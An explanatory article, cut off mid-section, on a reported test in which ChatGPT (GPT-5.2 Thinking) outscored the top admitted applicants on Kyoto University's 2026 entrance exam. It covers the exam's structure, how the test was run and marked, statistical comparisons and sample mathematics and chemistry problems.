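# ChatGPT's results on Kyoto University's 2026 entrance exam

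## What is Kyoto University's entrance exam, and what was ChatGPT reported to have done on it?

In April 2026 the Tokyo AI company LifePrompt reported that ChatGPT had scored above the best admitted applicant on Kyoto University's entrance exam, held two months earlier. According to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*, ChatGPT earned 771 points for the Faculty of Law and 1,176 for the Faculty of Medicine. The maximum scores are 885 and 1,275, so it earned about 87% of the available points in law and 92% in medicine.

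### Two exams, one total

Kyoto University is a Japanese national university with ten faculties. It admits most of its students through a two-stage process called general selection. In January, applicants sit the Common Test, a national, mostly multiple-choice exam whose marks count towards admission to public universities. In February, those who have applied to Kyoto sit a second-stage exam that the university writes and marks itself.

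Most questions on the second-stage exam require a written explanation, proof, translation or essay, for which markers can give partial credit. In the 2026 English paper, for example, applicants translated passages about airborne organisms and Mesopotamian inscriptions into Japanese, according to *令和8年度 外国語（英語）*, Kyoto University's notes on that paper.

Under Kyoto University's admissions guide for 2026, *令和８年度 京都大学 一般選抜 学生募集要項* (2025), each faculty then rescales the Common Test marks to its own weighting and adds the second-stage marks to get the applicant's total score. The faculty also considers the applicant's high-school report.

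ChatGPT's total scores of 771 in law and 1,176 in medicine include the Common Test. The second stage alone is worth at most 600 points in law and 1,000 in medicine, and Kyodo News reported that LifePrompt had added the Common Test marks. Some reports could give a different impression, such as Japan Forward's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exams* (2026), which mentions only the second-stage papers.

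Kyoto University has no single entrance exam, because each applicant chooses one faculty, and in some cases a department or a humanities or science track within it, and sits the papers that faculty requires. The maximum total ranges from 750 points in the Faculty of Letters to 1,275 in medicine. Applicants cannot apply to two Kyoto faculties in the same round, or to both Kyoto and another national university's first-round exam. Engineering and agriculture let applicants rank several departments, but only within the one faculty. A human applicant therefore gets one total, whereas LifePrompt could calculate ChatGPT's total for as many faculties as it liked.

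The Faculty of Medicine has two departments with different maximum scores. Human Health Sciences, which trains nurses and therapists, has a maximum of 1,025. ChatGPT's reported score of 1,176 is higher than that, so it must be for the other department, which trains doctors. "Medicine" refers to that department from here on.

### What each paper is worth

The points and times below come from the admissions guide.

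| | Law: points | Law: time | Medicine: points | Medicine: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Test, rescaled | 285 | | 275 | |
| Japanese | 150 | 120 min | 150 | 90 min |
| Geography or history | 100 | 90 min | – | |
| Mathematics | 150 | 120 min | 250 | 150 min |
| Science (two subjects) | – | | 300 | 180 min |
| Foreign language | 200 | 120 min | 300 | 120 min |
| Second stage, sum | 600 | 450 min | 1,000 | 540 min |
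| **Total score** | **885** | | **1,275** | |

Law applicants choose one subject from geography, Japanese history and world history. Medical applicants choose two from physics, chemistry and biology. The foreign language can be English, German, French or Chinese. The two mathematics papers differ in length, and the medical one also covers Mathematics III, which includes most of the calculus taught in Japanese high schools.

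The faculties rescale the January Common Test in different ways. Law applicants take eight subjects worth 950 marks in total, and the faculty multiplies their score by 0.3, for a maximum of 285. A law applicant who loses ten marks therefore loses three points out of 885. Medicine converts each subject separately. It scales Japanese, mathematics, science and the foreign language from 200 marks each to 50 points each, but scales the single paper in geography, history or civics from 100 marks to 50 points. A mark lost on that paper therefore lowers an applicant's total by twice as much as a mark lost in mathematics. The scaling produces fractions, and Kyoto publishes its totals to two decimal places.

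The Common Test, held in January, supplies 22% of the total score in medicine and 32% in law. The subject weights differ much more. Across both stages, mathematics and science make up 51% of the total in medicine and 27% in law, while Japanese, geography, history and civics make up 20% in medicine and 42% in law.

The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*, a summary of a report in the business newspaper Nikkei, said that OpenAI's model scored above 90% in physics and chemistry on the University of Tokyo's exam but struggled with Japanese and history. If the model had the same strengths and weaknesses on Kyoto's papers, its score rate would be higher in medicine than in law just because the two faculties weight subjects differently. The gap between 92% in medicine and 87% in law is therefore not evidence that the medical papers were easier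 for it.

### The days of the exam and the people who sat it

The second-stage exam took place on Wednesday 25 and Thursday 26 February 2026, with two papers a day. Law applicants took Japanese and mathematics on the first day, then the foreign language and geography or history on the second. Medical applicants took the same subjects in the same order, except that science replaced geography or history. The papers lasted seven and a half hours in total for law and nine for medicine.

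Applicants may have pencils, an eraser, a small sharpener, a plain analogue clock and little else on their desks. Anyone who uses or carries a phone, smartwatch, smart glasses or electronic dictionary during a paper faces disqualification for cheating.

Medical applicants returned on 27 February for an interview. The interview carries no points, so it is not in the table, but the department can reject an applicant based on it, regardless of their marks. Kyoto University announced the results at noon on 10 March.

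Kyoto University's *2026年度 入試の状況等* reports that 8,015 people applied across all faculties that year, 7,648 completed the second-stage exam, and 2,682 passed. In law, 807 sat the exam and 316 passed. In medicine, 251 sat it and 105 passed. These figures exclude another 171 people who won places through a separate route that uses school records, essays and interviews alongside the Common Test.

The pass rates of 35% overall and 42% in medicine are a poor measure of how hard the exam is, because most of the selection happens before February. Online registration opened on 19 January, the day after the Common Test ended, so applicants could check their own answers and judge whether Kyoto was realistic before using their only first-round application on it. Faculties may then screen out applicants based on their Common Test marks. Law does so only when applications exceed about 3.5 times the number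 of places. Medicine requires at least 700 marks out of 1,000 and keeps only about three applicants per place; in 2026 it let 254 of 267 through. The top admitted applicant, whose total ChatGPT exceeded, therefore had the highest score in an already strong group.

### LifePrompt, Kawai Juku and GPT-5.2 Thinking

LifePrompt helps other companies adopt AI. It builds AI agents that do office work and converts clients' internal documents into a form that AI systems can use. Its head, Satoshi Endo, graduated in engineering from the University of Tokyo in 2021 and founded the firm in 2023.

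The exam tests are a sideline for LifePrompt that has brought the company a good deal of press. In slides for a Tokyo education council, *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力* ("The shape of organisations in the age of AI, and the abilities to acquire"), Endo (遠藤, 2025) listed five tests run between July 2023 and March 2025, three on the Common Test and two on the University of Tokyo's exam. He said he chose entrance exams because most Japanese people know them well. Kyoto's exam is not on the list, so there is no earlier LifePrompt score on it to compare with the 2026 result.

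LifePrompt clearly stands to benefit from a striking result. On the same slide, Endo concluded that anyone could now cheaply hire a mind of University of Tokyo standard, which is roughly what his firm sells. However, Kyoto University published the human scores and outside teachers marked ChatGPT's written answers, so LifePrompt did not control those parts of the comparison.

Those teachers came from Kawai Juku, one of Japan's largest private exam-preparation schools. *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (Asia News Network, 2026), a report from the newspaper Yomiuri, calls it a major prep school for university entrance exams. Its teachers know what examiners look for, but they are not Kyoto's examiners, and the university did not help mark ChatGPT's answers.

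According to The Asia Business Daily, LifePrompt and Kawai Juku worked with Nikkei to test three models on the entrance exams for both Kyoto University and the University of Tokyo. The models were GPT-5.2 Thinking from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Pro Preview from Google and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic. GPT-5.2 Thinking beat the top human total in every track and faculty tested.

The Common Test, the first stage, came before the February papers. GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026) reported that Nikkei and LifePrompt gave several models, including GPT-5.2 Thinking, the questions from the test of 17 and 18 January. ChatGPT scored 97% across 15 subjects, with full marks in nine, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. Its worst subject was Japanese, at 90%.

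In nearly all the coverage, "ChatGPT" refers to GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI announced it in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* on 11 December 2025 as one of three versions. Instant answers quickly and suits everyday questions. Thinking works through a problem at length before replying, and OpenAI recommended it for mathematics, logic and long documents. Pro takes longer still and is meant for the hardest questions. Pro ranked above Thinking, so the Asia Business Daily was not quite right to describe the three models in the test as each company's most advanced. The difference was small on some tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Pro scored 93.2% and Thinking 92.4%.

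A strong result in mathematics was to be expected from this model, because OpenAI had already reported a perfect score for it on the 2025 AIME, an American competition for high-school students. However, AIME answers are whole numbers marked only right or wrong, while Kyoto's markers also assess the reasoning. OpenAI released the model more than two months before applicants took the Kyoto exam, so the questions cannot have been in its original training data.

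## How was the test run and marked?

LifePrompt turned the exam papers into images, gave them to ChatGPT and passed its written answers to Kawai Juku's teachers for marking. Kyodo News and Japan Forward both outlined this process when they reported the company's announcement of 27 April 2026.

The coverage lacks much of the detail, especially for the second-stage exam. The table compares what Kyodo News, GMT8 Press, Japan Forward and The Asia Business Daily reported about the two stages.

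| | Common Test | Kyoto second-stage exam |
|---|---|---|
| Exam dates | 17–18 January | 25–26 February |
| First reports of the result | 20 January | 27 April |
| Date of the run | 17–20 January | Not stated |
| Form of the questions | Not stated | Images |
| Web search | Blocked | Not stated |
| Prompts, thinking time, tools | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number of attempts | Not stated | Not stated |

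### Images in, text out

ChatGPT received the papers as images, so it had to read the printed Japanese, formulas and diagrams before answering. The text in the Japanese paper runs in vertical columns. ChatGPT would lose marks if it misread a character or axis label, so this step is more likely to have lowered its score than raised it. OpenAI had said GPT-5.2 was better at image perception than earlier models.

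An easier way to present the exam is to type out the questions and use images only for the figures, as Toshin, a rival chain of prep schools, did in its own test on the University of Tokyo's exam.

When a question sets no length limit, applicants can judge how much to write from the space on the answer sheet, but a model given only the question pages cannot. Toshin dealt with this by counting the lines on the Tokyo answer sheets and giving its models a limit of 30 characters per line. The coverage of LifePrompt's test does not mention a similar step.

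The Asia Business Daily reported that some answers lost points for being too long, apparently on the Tokyo exam. If ChatGPT had no information about the size of Kyoto's answer spaces, it may have lost points in the same way, or the markers may have accepted answers too long for an applicant to fit on the sheet.

Time limits probably made no difference. In Toshin's test, the models took a minute or two on each history paper and less than 20 minutes on mathematics.

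### Kawai Juku's marking

Kawai Juku's teachers seem to have marked only the answers that needed judgement. Asia News Network, describing the Tokyo exam, said that they evaluated the answers in written form. Short answers don't need an expert to mark them, and Kyoto's Japanese history paper has many. In the sample answers that Kyoto University (2026) published, nearly all of those for the first three parts are names, terms or dates, such as "Ōnin War" or "1946".

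The examiners later found, though, that one short-answer question in that paper had no valid answer. It concerned a law that restricted attendance at political meetings, and they had expected the Public Order and Police Act. But the question referred to a declaration of 1924, and some textbooks mention that a 1922 amendment had already allowed adult women to attend such meetings. It is unclear how Kawai Juku or LifePrompt treated this question, but a single short answer could hardly affect a total out of 885.

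The written answers matter far more, because Kawai Juku's teachers and Kyoto's examiners may not have been equally strict. A practice exam can avoid this problem because the same markers can grade the AI and the human candidates, but its results are weaker evidence of how an AI would do on the real exam. In 2016 the National Institute of Informatics entered its AI for a written practice exam for University of Tokyo applicants, run with the prep school Yoyogi Seminar (NII, 2016).

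Kawai Juku is about as good a substitute for Kyoto's examiners as LifePrompt could have found. It runs and marks practice exams for Kyoto applicants, and consistently generous marking would mislead its own students about their chances. But Kyoto's examiners could still have given a clumsy translation or a half-explained argument a different number of points.

By Kyodo News' figures, ChatGPT beat the highest passing score by 37 points in law and 78 in medicine. Markers have the most room for judgement in Japanese and the foreign language, which together carry 350 second-stage points in law and 450 in medicine. Generous marking of those two papers would explain the whole lead only if Kawai Juku had overmarked them by about 11% of the available points in law and 17% in medicine. Two sets of markers could conceivably differ by 11% on translations and essays, but a difference of 17% is harder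 to believe, so the medical result is more reliable than the law result.

The teachers very probably knew they were marking an AI's work. According to The Asia Business Daily, some of them had also marked the previous year's answers, and they said the written arguments had improved a good deal since then. They may have learned where the answers came from only after marking them, but the coverage does not mention any attempt to hide this, such as mixing in answers from human students.

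That knowledge could have raised or lowered the marks, since a teacher might be impressed by a machine's fluency or might look harder for its mistakes. The teachers gave ChatGPT only 25% in world history on the Tokyo exam, which is good evidence that they were not always generous.

The best check would be for someone else to mark ChatGPT's answers again using Kawai Juku's marking scheme. None of the reports on the April results mentions that either is available.

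### Adding up the total

The Common Test marks in ChatGPT's totals almost certainly came from the January run, which used the same model. LifePrompt had to rescale them the way each faculty does. The reported totals have no decimals, probably because they were rounded for reporting, as Kyodo News did with the human scores.

The choice of subjects could have made a bigger difference. Human applicants take only some of the geography, history and science papers, but ChatGPT could be given them all, and probably was. The Asia Business Daily reported 11 subjects for each university. Only eight are needed to calculate both the law and medical totals, counting the humanities and science versions of Japanese and mathematics separately. Adding the two remaining geography and history papers and the third science would make 11.

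The reports do not say which subjects LifePrompt counted towards the totals. If it took the best mark in each group, ChatGPT had an advantage over human applicants, who also choose their strongest subject but have to prepare for it long before the exam and cannot swap it once they know their marks.

In law, the chosen geography or history paper is worth 100 points, and ChatGPT's lead was 37. If its best and worst marks in those subjects were more than 37 points apart, the choice of subject could decide whether it beat the top applicant. Such a gap seems possible, since it scored 25% in world history at Tokyo. In medicine, each science is worth 150 points, and swapping one for another would have to lower its score by 78 points to change the result. That is much less likely, because it did so well in science.

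### Could ChatGPT have found the answers online?

Answers to Japan's best-known entrance exams appear online soon after the papers end. Toshin was concerned about this, so it ran its test on the exam days, as soon as the papers were over. LifePrompt announced its results 60 days after the exam, but without the date of its test, we can't tell how many answers were already online when it ran.

The run may have been early. A list of past tests that 遠藤 presented in 2025 dates both earlier University of Tokyo tests to March, which suggests that LifePrompt usually starts testing within weeks of the exam. The models it chose for 2026 were also slightly old. Google and Anthropic both released newer versions in February, in time for Toshin to use them on the exam days. This could be because LifePrompt started early, or because it kept the models from January so that the same ones took both stages.

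The model was released before the exam, so it could not have memorised the questions. But if web search was switched on, ChatGPT could have looked up a prep school's answers during the test.

According to Kyodo News, LifePrompt blocked access to search engines for the Common Test, so ChatGPT relied on what it had already learned. The company had good reason to do the same for the second stage, because looking up the answers would have made the score meaningless, but none of the April reports confirms that it did.

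The marks are better evidence against copying. Model answers to Tokyo's world history paper would have been about as easy to find as those to its mathematics paper, yet ChatGPT got full marks in mathematics and only a quarter of the marks in world history. A model copying answers should have done reasonably well in both. GPT-5.2 also scored more than 80% in Toshin's same-day test, when answers had had very little time to spread. Both results are from the Tokyo exam, but if LifePrompt ran the two universities' papers under the same conditions, these results make it unlikely that leaked answers explain the Kyoto scores.

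### Was it a typical run?

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so another run would probably have produced a different total. The reports give one total for each faculty and do not mention repeat runs. LifePrompt may have run each paper once, which would have limited the marking by hand, or it may have run some papers several times and sent Kawai Juku one set of answers. If it picked the best set, the totals are too high.

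A total is steadier than a single mark because good and bad luck on different papers partly cancel out. Suppose that ChatGPT's mark on each of the four second-stage law papers typically varied by 10 points between runs, independently of the others. The total would then typically vary by 20 points (√(4 × 10²)) rather than 40, because independent variations add up as squares. A lead of 37 points is nearly twice that, and the lead of 78 in medicine, which also has four papers, is nearly four times. The 10-point figure is only an assumption, and essay marks could vary more.

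The University of Tokyo's exam is also a rough second trial, with different questions at a similar level. ChatGPT's wins across the two universities are not fully independent, because Kyoto's faculties share many papers and every total includes the same Common Test run. But luck on one or two papers could not have produced all of these wins.

Reporting the best of three models' results as the headline also favours a lucky run, though probably not by much. On the Tokyo science papers, ChatGPT finished only seven points ahead of Google's model.

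The missing settings make the test difficult to repeat. It matters, for example, how long the model had to think and whether it could run code to check its calculations, since applicants may not even use a calculator. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) describes a newspaper's test of three chatbots on South Korea's college entrance exam. A paid version of Claude answered all 46 mathematics questions correctly, while the free version of ChatGPT answered 32. The newspaper cautioned that this was not a controlled ranking, because timings, settings and tool use differed. LifePrompt did name the exact model it used, so there is no reason to expect the free version of ChatGPT to match that model's Kyoto scores.

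## How did ChatGPT's totals compare with those of admitted applicants?

ChatGPT's totals exceeded the highest passing scores by about 36 points in law and about 78 in medicine. In the table, the human figures come from Kyoto University's 2026 admissions statistics, and ChatGPT's totals come from Kyodo News.

| | Law: points | Law: score rate | Medicine: points | Medicine: score rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
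| Maximum | 885 | 100% | 1,275 | 100% |
| **ChatGPT** | **771** | **87.1%** | **1,176** | **92.2%** |
| Highest passing score | 734.91 | 83.0% | 1,098.25 | 86.1% |
| Mean of admitted applicants | 601.63 | 68.0% | 940.75 | 73.8% |
| Lowest passing score | 558.08 | 63.1% | 876.62 | 68.8% |

Kyodo News dropped the decimals from the human scores, so 734.91 became 734 and ChatGPT's lead in law looked like 37 points. If it also dropped the decimals from ChatGPT's totals, the true lead is between 36.1 and 37.1 points in law and between 77.8 and 78.7 in medicine.

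### How big is the lead?

The highest and lowest totals among the 316 people admitted to law were 177 points apart, and ChatGPT's lead was about a fifth of that gap. Among the 105 people admitted to medicine, the gap was 222 points and ChatGPT's lead was just over a third of it.

In law, ChatGPT lost 114 points and the top applicant lost 150. In medicine, ChatGPT lost 99 and the top applicant lost 177.

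ChatGPT scored 169 points above the mean total of admitted applicants in law and 235 above it in medicine. Most admitted applicants scored far below the highest total. In law, the mean was 44 points above the lowest passing score and 133 below the highest, and medicine has a similar pattern. This is normal for a competitive exam, where many applicants score close to the cut-off and very few score far above it.

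The published figures allow a rough estimate of how rare a human with ChatGPT's total would be. The estimate assumes that the totals of all 807 people who sat the law exam follow a bell curve and that the faculty admitted the top 39%. On such a curve, the average total of those above the cut-off is 0.71 standard deviations higher than the cut-off. The actual gap is 43.55 points, so one standard deviation is about 62 points, and the average for everyone who sat the exam is about 541. The same method gives a standard deviation of 88 and an average of 858 for medicine.

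The curve fits the top scores well. It predicts best totals of about 737 in law and 1,107 in medicine, close to the actual 734.91 and 1,098.25. ChatGPT's totals are 3.7 standard deviations above the average in law and 3.6 in medicine. About one applicant in 10,000 would score that high in law, and one in 6,000 in medicine. If as many people sat the exam each year as in 2026, that would be one person about every 13 years in law and every 25 years in medicine, where far fewer people sit it. Bell curves are least reliable at their far ends, so these figures could easily be several times too high or too low. They suggest that ChatGPT's totals would be unusual for a human but achievable.

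ChatGPT's lead over the lowest passing score is much safer than its lead over the top applicant. It beat the lowest passing score by 213 points in law and 299 in medicine. It would have failed in law only if Kawai Juku's teachers had overmarked its second-stage papers by more than a third of the available points.

### The Common Test result

The medical total of 1,176 must include the Common Test, because the second stage is worth at most 1,000 points.

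In January, ChatGPT averaged 96.9 out of 100 across 15 Common Test subjects, according to GMT8 Press. Kyodo News reported that it got full marks in nine of them, including mathematics, chemistry, informatics, and politics and economy. The other six must have averaged about 92, so most of their scores must have been close to the lowest, 90% in Japanese.

Most human test-takers did much worse than ChatGPT. The educational publisher Obunsha's *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026), a round-up of the year's results, put the national average at 56.6% over a typical set of seven subjects. The average in Japanese was 116 marks out of 200. The two main mathematics papers, on which ChatGPT apparently lost no marks, had averages of 47 and 55 out of 100. Japanese was ChatGPT's weakest subject, but its score of about 180 would still have placed it in the top 4% nationally, which began at 171.

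The national average is a low standard for Kyoto, though. *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) cited Kawai Juku's estimate that applicants needed 89% on the Common Test for an even chance of entering the University of Tokyo's Humanities I, the track that leads mainly to law. The best applicants to Kyoto's law and medical faculties probably scored around that level or higher, so ChatGPT outscored them on this test by perhaps five or ten percentage points.

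Part of that advantage may come from the English listening test, which carries 100 of the 200 marks in English. Even strong applicants lose marks on it, and a score of 87 was enough to reach the top 4%. Applicants have to follow recordings, but it is unclear from the coverage whether ChatGPT received the audio or a transcript. A transcript would have made the questions easier.

### What ChatGPT must have scored on the second stage

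The reports give no separate total for Kyoto's own papers, but the Common Test can supply only so many points. Subtracting its maximum from ChatGPT's total gives the lowest score that ChatGPT can have earned on the second stage:

- Law: 771 − 285 = 486 of 600 points, or 81%.
- Medicine: 1,176 − 275 = 901 of 1,000 points, or 90%.

If LifePrompt used those marks, the January result narrows this further. ChatGPT lost about 20 of the 200 marks in Japanese, or six points in law and five in medicine after rescaling. It must have made up those points on the second stage, so the minimum rises to 492 in law and 906 in medicine.

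ChatGPT scored at least 90% in every Common Test subject, which gave it at least 256.5 points toward its total in law and 247.5 in medicine. Its second-stage score in each was therefore at most its total minus those points.

| ChatGPT's second-stage score | Law (of 600) | Medicine (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, with full Common Test marks | 486 (81.0%) | 901 (90.1%) |
| Minimum, allowing for its Japanese mark | 492 (82.0%) | 906 (90.6%) |
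| Estimate, with 97% on the Common Test | 495 (82.4%) | 909 (90.9%) |
| Maximum, with 90% on the Common Test | 515 (85.8%) | 929 (92.9%) |

The 97% estimate is the average over all 15 subjects. Each faculty counts only some of them, but the true figure can't be far from 97%.

Nearly all the points ChatGPT lost were on Kyoto's own papers: about 105 of the 114 in law and 91 of the 99 in medicine. The Common Test raised its overall score rate somewhat, particularly in law, where the rate was 87% overall but probably about 82% on Kyoto's papers alone. Leaving out the Common Test hardly changes the result in medicine, where ChatGPT's points on Kyoto's papers alone exceeded the lowest passing score of 876.62, which includes the Common Test.

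### Did it beat the top applicants on the written papers?

ChatGPT's lead in the total could in principle come entirely from the multiple-choice Common Test. The university publishes only totals, so we don't know the top applicants' second-stage scores, but we can calculate how low their Common Test scores would have to be to explain the whole lead.

If the top medical applicant had matched ChatGPT on the second stage, their Common Test score would have been only about 189 out of 275, or 69%. The department requires 700 of the 1,000 original Common Test marks to sit the second stage, so its best applicant would have barely qualified. That is very unlikely, so ChatGPT almost certainly beat that applicant on the second stage too.

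In law, the corresponding figure is about 240 of 285 points, or 84%. That is possible, though it seems low for the faculty's top applicant. If the top applicant scored 90% on the Common Test, about 20 points of ChatGPT's lead came from that test and 16 from the second stage; at 95%, the split would be about six and 30.

ChatGPT's 16-point lead over the top law applicant is less than 3% of the second-stage points, and slightly generous marking of the Japanese and foreign-language papers could produce it. The evidence that ChatGPT got a higher total is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it wrote better answers.

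### Who the highest passing score covers

The highest passing score is the best total among people who passed general selection for one faculty in one year, based on totals when the university announced the results. For law and economics, it excludes a separate selection for applicants from foreign schools.

It also leaves out everyone admitted on the basis of school records, essays and interviews, a route that took 16 people into law and four into medicine in 2026. Kyoto University gives participation in mathematics and science Olympiads as an example of the achievements it considers for this route, so a few of the strongest school-leavers may never have sat the February papers. Others chose the University of Tokyo instead. The top-scoring admitted applicant, whom ChatGPT beat, may therefore not have been the strongest student of that age in Japan.

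The comparison also leaves out failed applicants. This makes no practical difference in law, because anyone who outscored the top admitted applicant would be very unlikely to have failed. In medicine, the interview can override the marks, so a rejected applicant could have scored above 1,098.25, although there is no sign that one did.

Applicants with lower totals than ChatGPT's may still have beaten it in individual subjects. The top applicant, for example, may have done better in Japanese but lost more points in mathematics. Other applicants may have beaten both of them in a single subject. Japan Forward wrote that ChatGPT "outscored every successful applicant", which is true of totals but could suggest that it did better in every subject.

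### The other eight faculties

The Asia Business Daily, citing Nikkei, reported that ChatGPT beat the top total in every faculty, but the coverage gives its scores only for law and medicine. For the other faculties, the official figures show the total it had to beat. Where a faculty has separate results for several departments or tracks, the table shows the one whose top applicant had the highest score rate.

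| Faculty | Maximum | Highest passing score | Score rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1,275 | 1,098.25 | 86.1% |
| Letters | 750 | 638.46 | 85.1% |
| Law | 885 | 734.91 | 83.0% |
| Economics (humanities track) | 850 | 696.62 | 82.0% |
| Science | 1,225 | 996.00 | 81.3% |
| Engineering (informatics) | 1,025 | 822.62 | 80.3% |
| Integrated Human Studies (humanities track) | 825 | 637.33 | 77.3% |
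| Agriculture | 1,050 | 787.40 | 75.0% |
| Pharmaceutical Sciences | 920 | 685.10 | 74.5% |
| Education (humanities track) | 915 | 659.55 | 72.1% |

Medicine and law were among the three hardest faculties to top by this measure, so LifePrompt did not pick easy cases when it published its two Kyoto results. ChatGPT's score rate in law, the lower of its two known results, is higher than the top applicant's rate in every faculty. This makes Nikkei's claim easy to believe, although score rates are not fully comparable between faculties with different weights.

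ChatGPT's lead was probably smallest in Letters. If it scored 87.1% there, as it did in Law, its total would have been about 653, only 15 points above the best applicant's. The same percentage in Education would have put it 138 points ahead.

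## How did ChatGPT do in each Kyoto subject, and what did the questions ask for?

ChatGPT got full marks on Kyoto's chemistry paper and both versions of its mathematics paper. The Asia Business Daily reported five perfect scores across Kyoto and the University of Tokyo. The other two were Tokyo's mathematics papers, so ChatGPT must have lost marks on every other Kyoto paper it took. The English-language reports do not give its marks on those papers.

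| Paper | Points in law | Points in medicine | ChatGPT's score rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (humanities version) | 150 | – | 100% |
| Mathematics (science version) | – | 250 | 100% |
| Chemistry | – | 150 | 100% |
| Physics or biology | – | 150 | Not reported |
| English | 200 | 300 | Not reported |
| Japanese (humanities version) | 150 | – | Not reported |
| Japanese (science version) | – | 150 | Not reported |
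| Geography or history | 100 | – | Not reported |

The table is based on the assumptions that LifePrompt counted chemistry as one of the two sciences for medicine and that each science is worth 150 of the 300 points.

Kyoto University applicants can pay 424 yen to receive their subject marks by post. The top applicants could use these to compare themselves with ChatGPT in each subject, but only if LifePrompt released the rest of ChatGPT's marks.

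### Mathematics

Kyoto's mathematics questions mostly require a full written argument. In its question policy, which covers every subject, Kyoto University tells applicants that a logically correct route to the answer matters as much as the answer, even in calculation questions. The examiners also try to avoid questions that applicants could solve by remembering a method, and they like to combine topics that schools teach separately.

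According to Kyoto University, the six questions in the 2026 science paper covered differentiation, vectors in space, integers, plane geometry, integration and probability. The five in the humanities paper covered basic calculus, vectors in space, integers, logarithms and sequences, and probability. The university describes the vector, integer and probability questions the same way for both papers, so the papers may have shared some questions. If they did, ChatGPT's two perfect scores are partly based on the same questions.

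For 2026, the university published the aim of each mathematics question but no solutions. An integer question from the 2025 science paper, which was not part of this test, shows what a complete answer involves. For 35 points, applicants had to find the smallest positive integer N that equals both 9z² and x⁶ + y⁴, where x, y and z are positive integers.

1. **Show that x and y are multiples of 3.** Both x⁶ and y⁴ are squares, and dividing a square by 3 always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1. Their sum, 9z², is a multiple of 3, so both remainders must be 0.
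2. **Try the smallest possible x, which is 3.** Writing y as 3b turns the equation into z² = 81 + 9b⁴. This makes z a multiple of 3 too, and writing it as 3c gives c² = 9 + b⁴, or (c − b²)(c + b²) = 9. The two factors must be 1 and 9, because 3 and 3 would make b zero. So c is 5 and b is 2, which gives y = 6, z = 15 and N = 2025.
3. **Rule out every larger x.** The next multiple of 3 is 6, and 6⁶ is already 46,656. No larger x can give a smaller N, so the answer is 2025.

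The answer is also the year of the exam, so an applicant could have guessed it, but a guess alone would have earned few of the 35 points under Kyoto's policy. The third step takes one line. Without it, the applicant has found a possible N but not shown that it is the smallest.

Applicants could also get full marks by finding 2025 and then checking every smaller possibility. A smaller N would need x to be at most 3 and y to be at most 6, so checking all 18 pairs would be a valid proof.

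The 2025 humanities paper had a shorter integer problem that is easy to get partly right. It asked for every positive integer n for which n² + n + 3 divides n⁴ + 6n² + 23. An applicant who tries small numbers will quickly find 1 and 2, but might stop there and miss 11.

To find all three, the applicant divides one expression by the other, which leaves a remainder of 11 − n. The remainder is zero when n is 11. For any other n, the divisor n² + n + 3 can divide the remainder only if it is no larger than the remainder's absolute value, which is true only for 1 and 2. The applicant must then check that both work, because this size condition is necessary but not sufficient. Kyoto's notes on the 2026 papers say the examiners look at whether applicants handle necessary and sufficient conditions properly.

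ChatGPT's perfect scores mean that Kawai Juku's teachers deducted no points from 11 answers of this kind. They could have missed or forgiven a small gap, but this would hardly affect the totals. Overmarking the science paper by 5% would have added 12.5 points to ChatGPT's medical total, far less than its lead of about 78 points over the top applicant.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro got full marks in three mathematics papers, according to The Asia Business Daily. The University of Tokyo has only two, so at least one of the three was Kyoto's. The best models came close to full marks on these papers, so mathematics scores are a poor way to compare them.

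### Chemistry

The chemistry mark depends less on the markers' judgment than any other mark reported for Kyoto does. The 2026 paper had four problems, and Kyoto University's answer key contains about 40 answers: numbers, formulas, equations, names, molecular structures and choices from a list. A teacher can mark nearly all of them right or wrong, so generous marking can't easily explain a perfect score.

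The first problem was about sulfide minerals and batteries. The worked solution in *2026年度 京大化学 第1問* (2026) describes it as fairly easy for Kyoto, and as one that applicants needed to finish quickly and without mistakes.

In its final part, a lead–acid battery, the kind found in cars, powers two electrolysis cells. One contains copper sulfate and has electrodes A and B, and the other contains sodium hydroxide and has electrodes C and D. While the current flows, the liquid in the battery loses 3.20 grams, and electrode B gives off 1.5 times as much gas by volume as electrode C. Applicants had to calculate how many grams of copper collect on electrode A.

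1. **Count the electrons leaving the battery.** Chemists count particles in moles, and one mole is about 6.0 × 10²³ of them. Each mole of electrons uses up one mole of sulfuric acid, which weighs 98 grams, and produces one mole of water, which weighs 18. The liquid therefore loses 80 grams per mole of electrons, and a loss of 3.20 grams means 0.040 moles.
2. **Divide them between the two cells.** Electrode B produces oxygen, which takes four electrons per molecule. Electrode C produces hydrogen, which takes two. With 1.5 times as much gas at B, the electrons divide in the ratio 1.5 × 4 to 1 × 2, or three to one. The copper cell gets 0.030 moles.
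3. **Convert electrons to copper.** Each copper atom takes two electrons, so 0.015 moles of copper collect on electrode A. At 64 grams per mole, that is 0.96 grams.

The most likely mistake is to forget the water in the first step and divide by 98, which gives an incorrect 0.78 grams of copper. It also makes an earlier answer wrong, since the electric charge that flowed comes out at about 3,150 coulombs instead of 3,860. ChatGPT apparently made no mistakes anywhere on the paper.

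Applicants had to see from a diagram that the two cells were connected in parallel, so that the current split between them. ChatGPT received the paper as images and had to do the same. A reader could catch a mistake by checking the numbers, though. If the cells were connected in series, the same electrons would pass through both, and B would give off half as much gas as C, not 1.5 times as much.

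Another part of the same problem tested geometry. An ionic crystal becomes unstable if its positive ions are so small that the negative ions around them touch one another. A drawing in the problem showed this for ions with six neighbours, where the smallest workable ratio of the positive ion's radius to the negative ion's is √2 − 1, or 0.41. Applicants also had to find the ratio for eight neighbours, which the drawing did not cover. In that case, the negative ions sit at the corners of a cube with the positive ion in the middle. The cube's long diagonal is √3 times its edge, so the ratio is √3 − 1, or 0.73, when neighbouring negative ions just touch.

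The other three problems were less routine. The second required applicants to derive formulas for linked chemical equilibria and match concentration curves to substances. The fourth required them to identify three sugars, work out the formula of a fatty acid and use experimental results to pick the right chain of sugars from a list.

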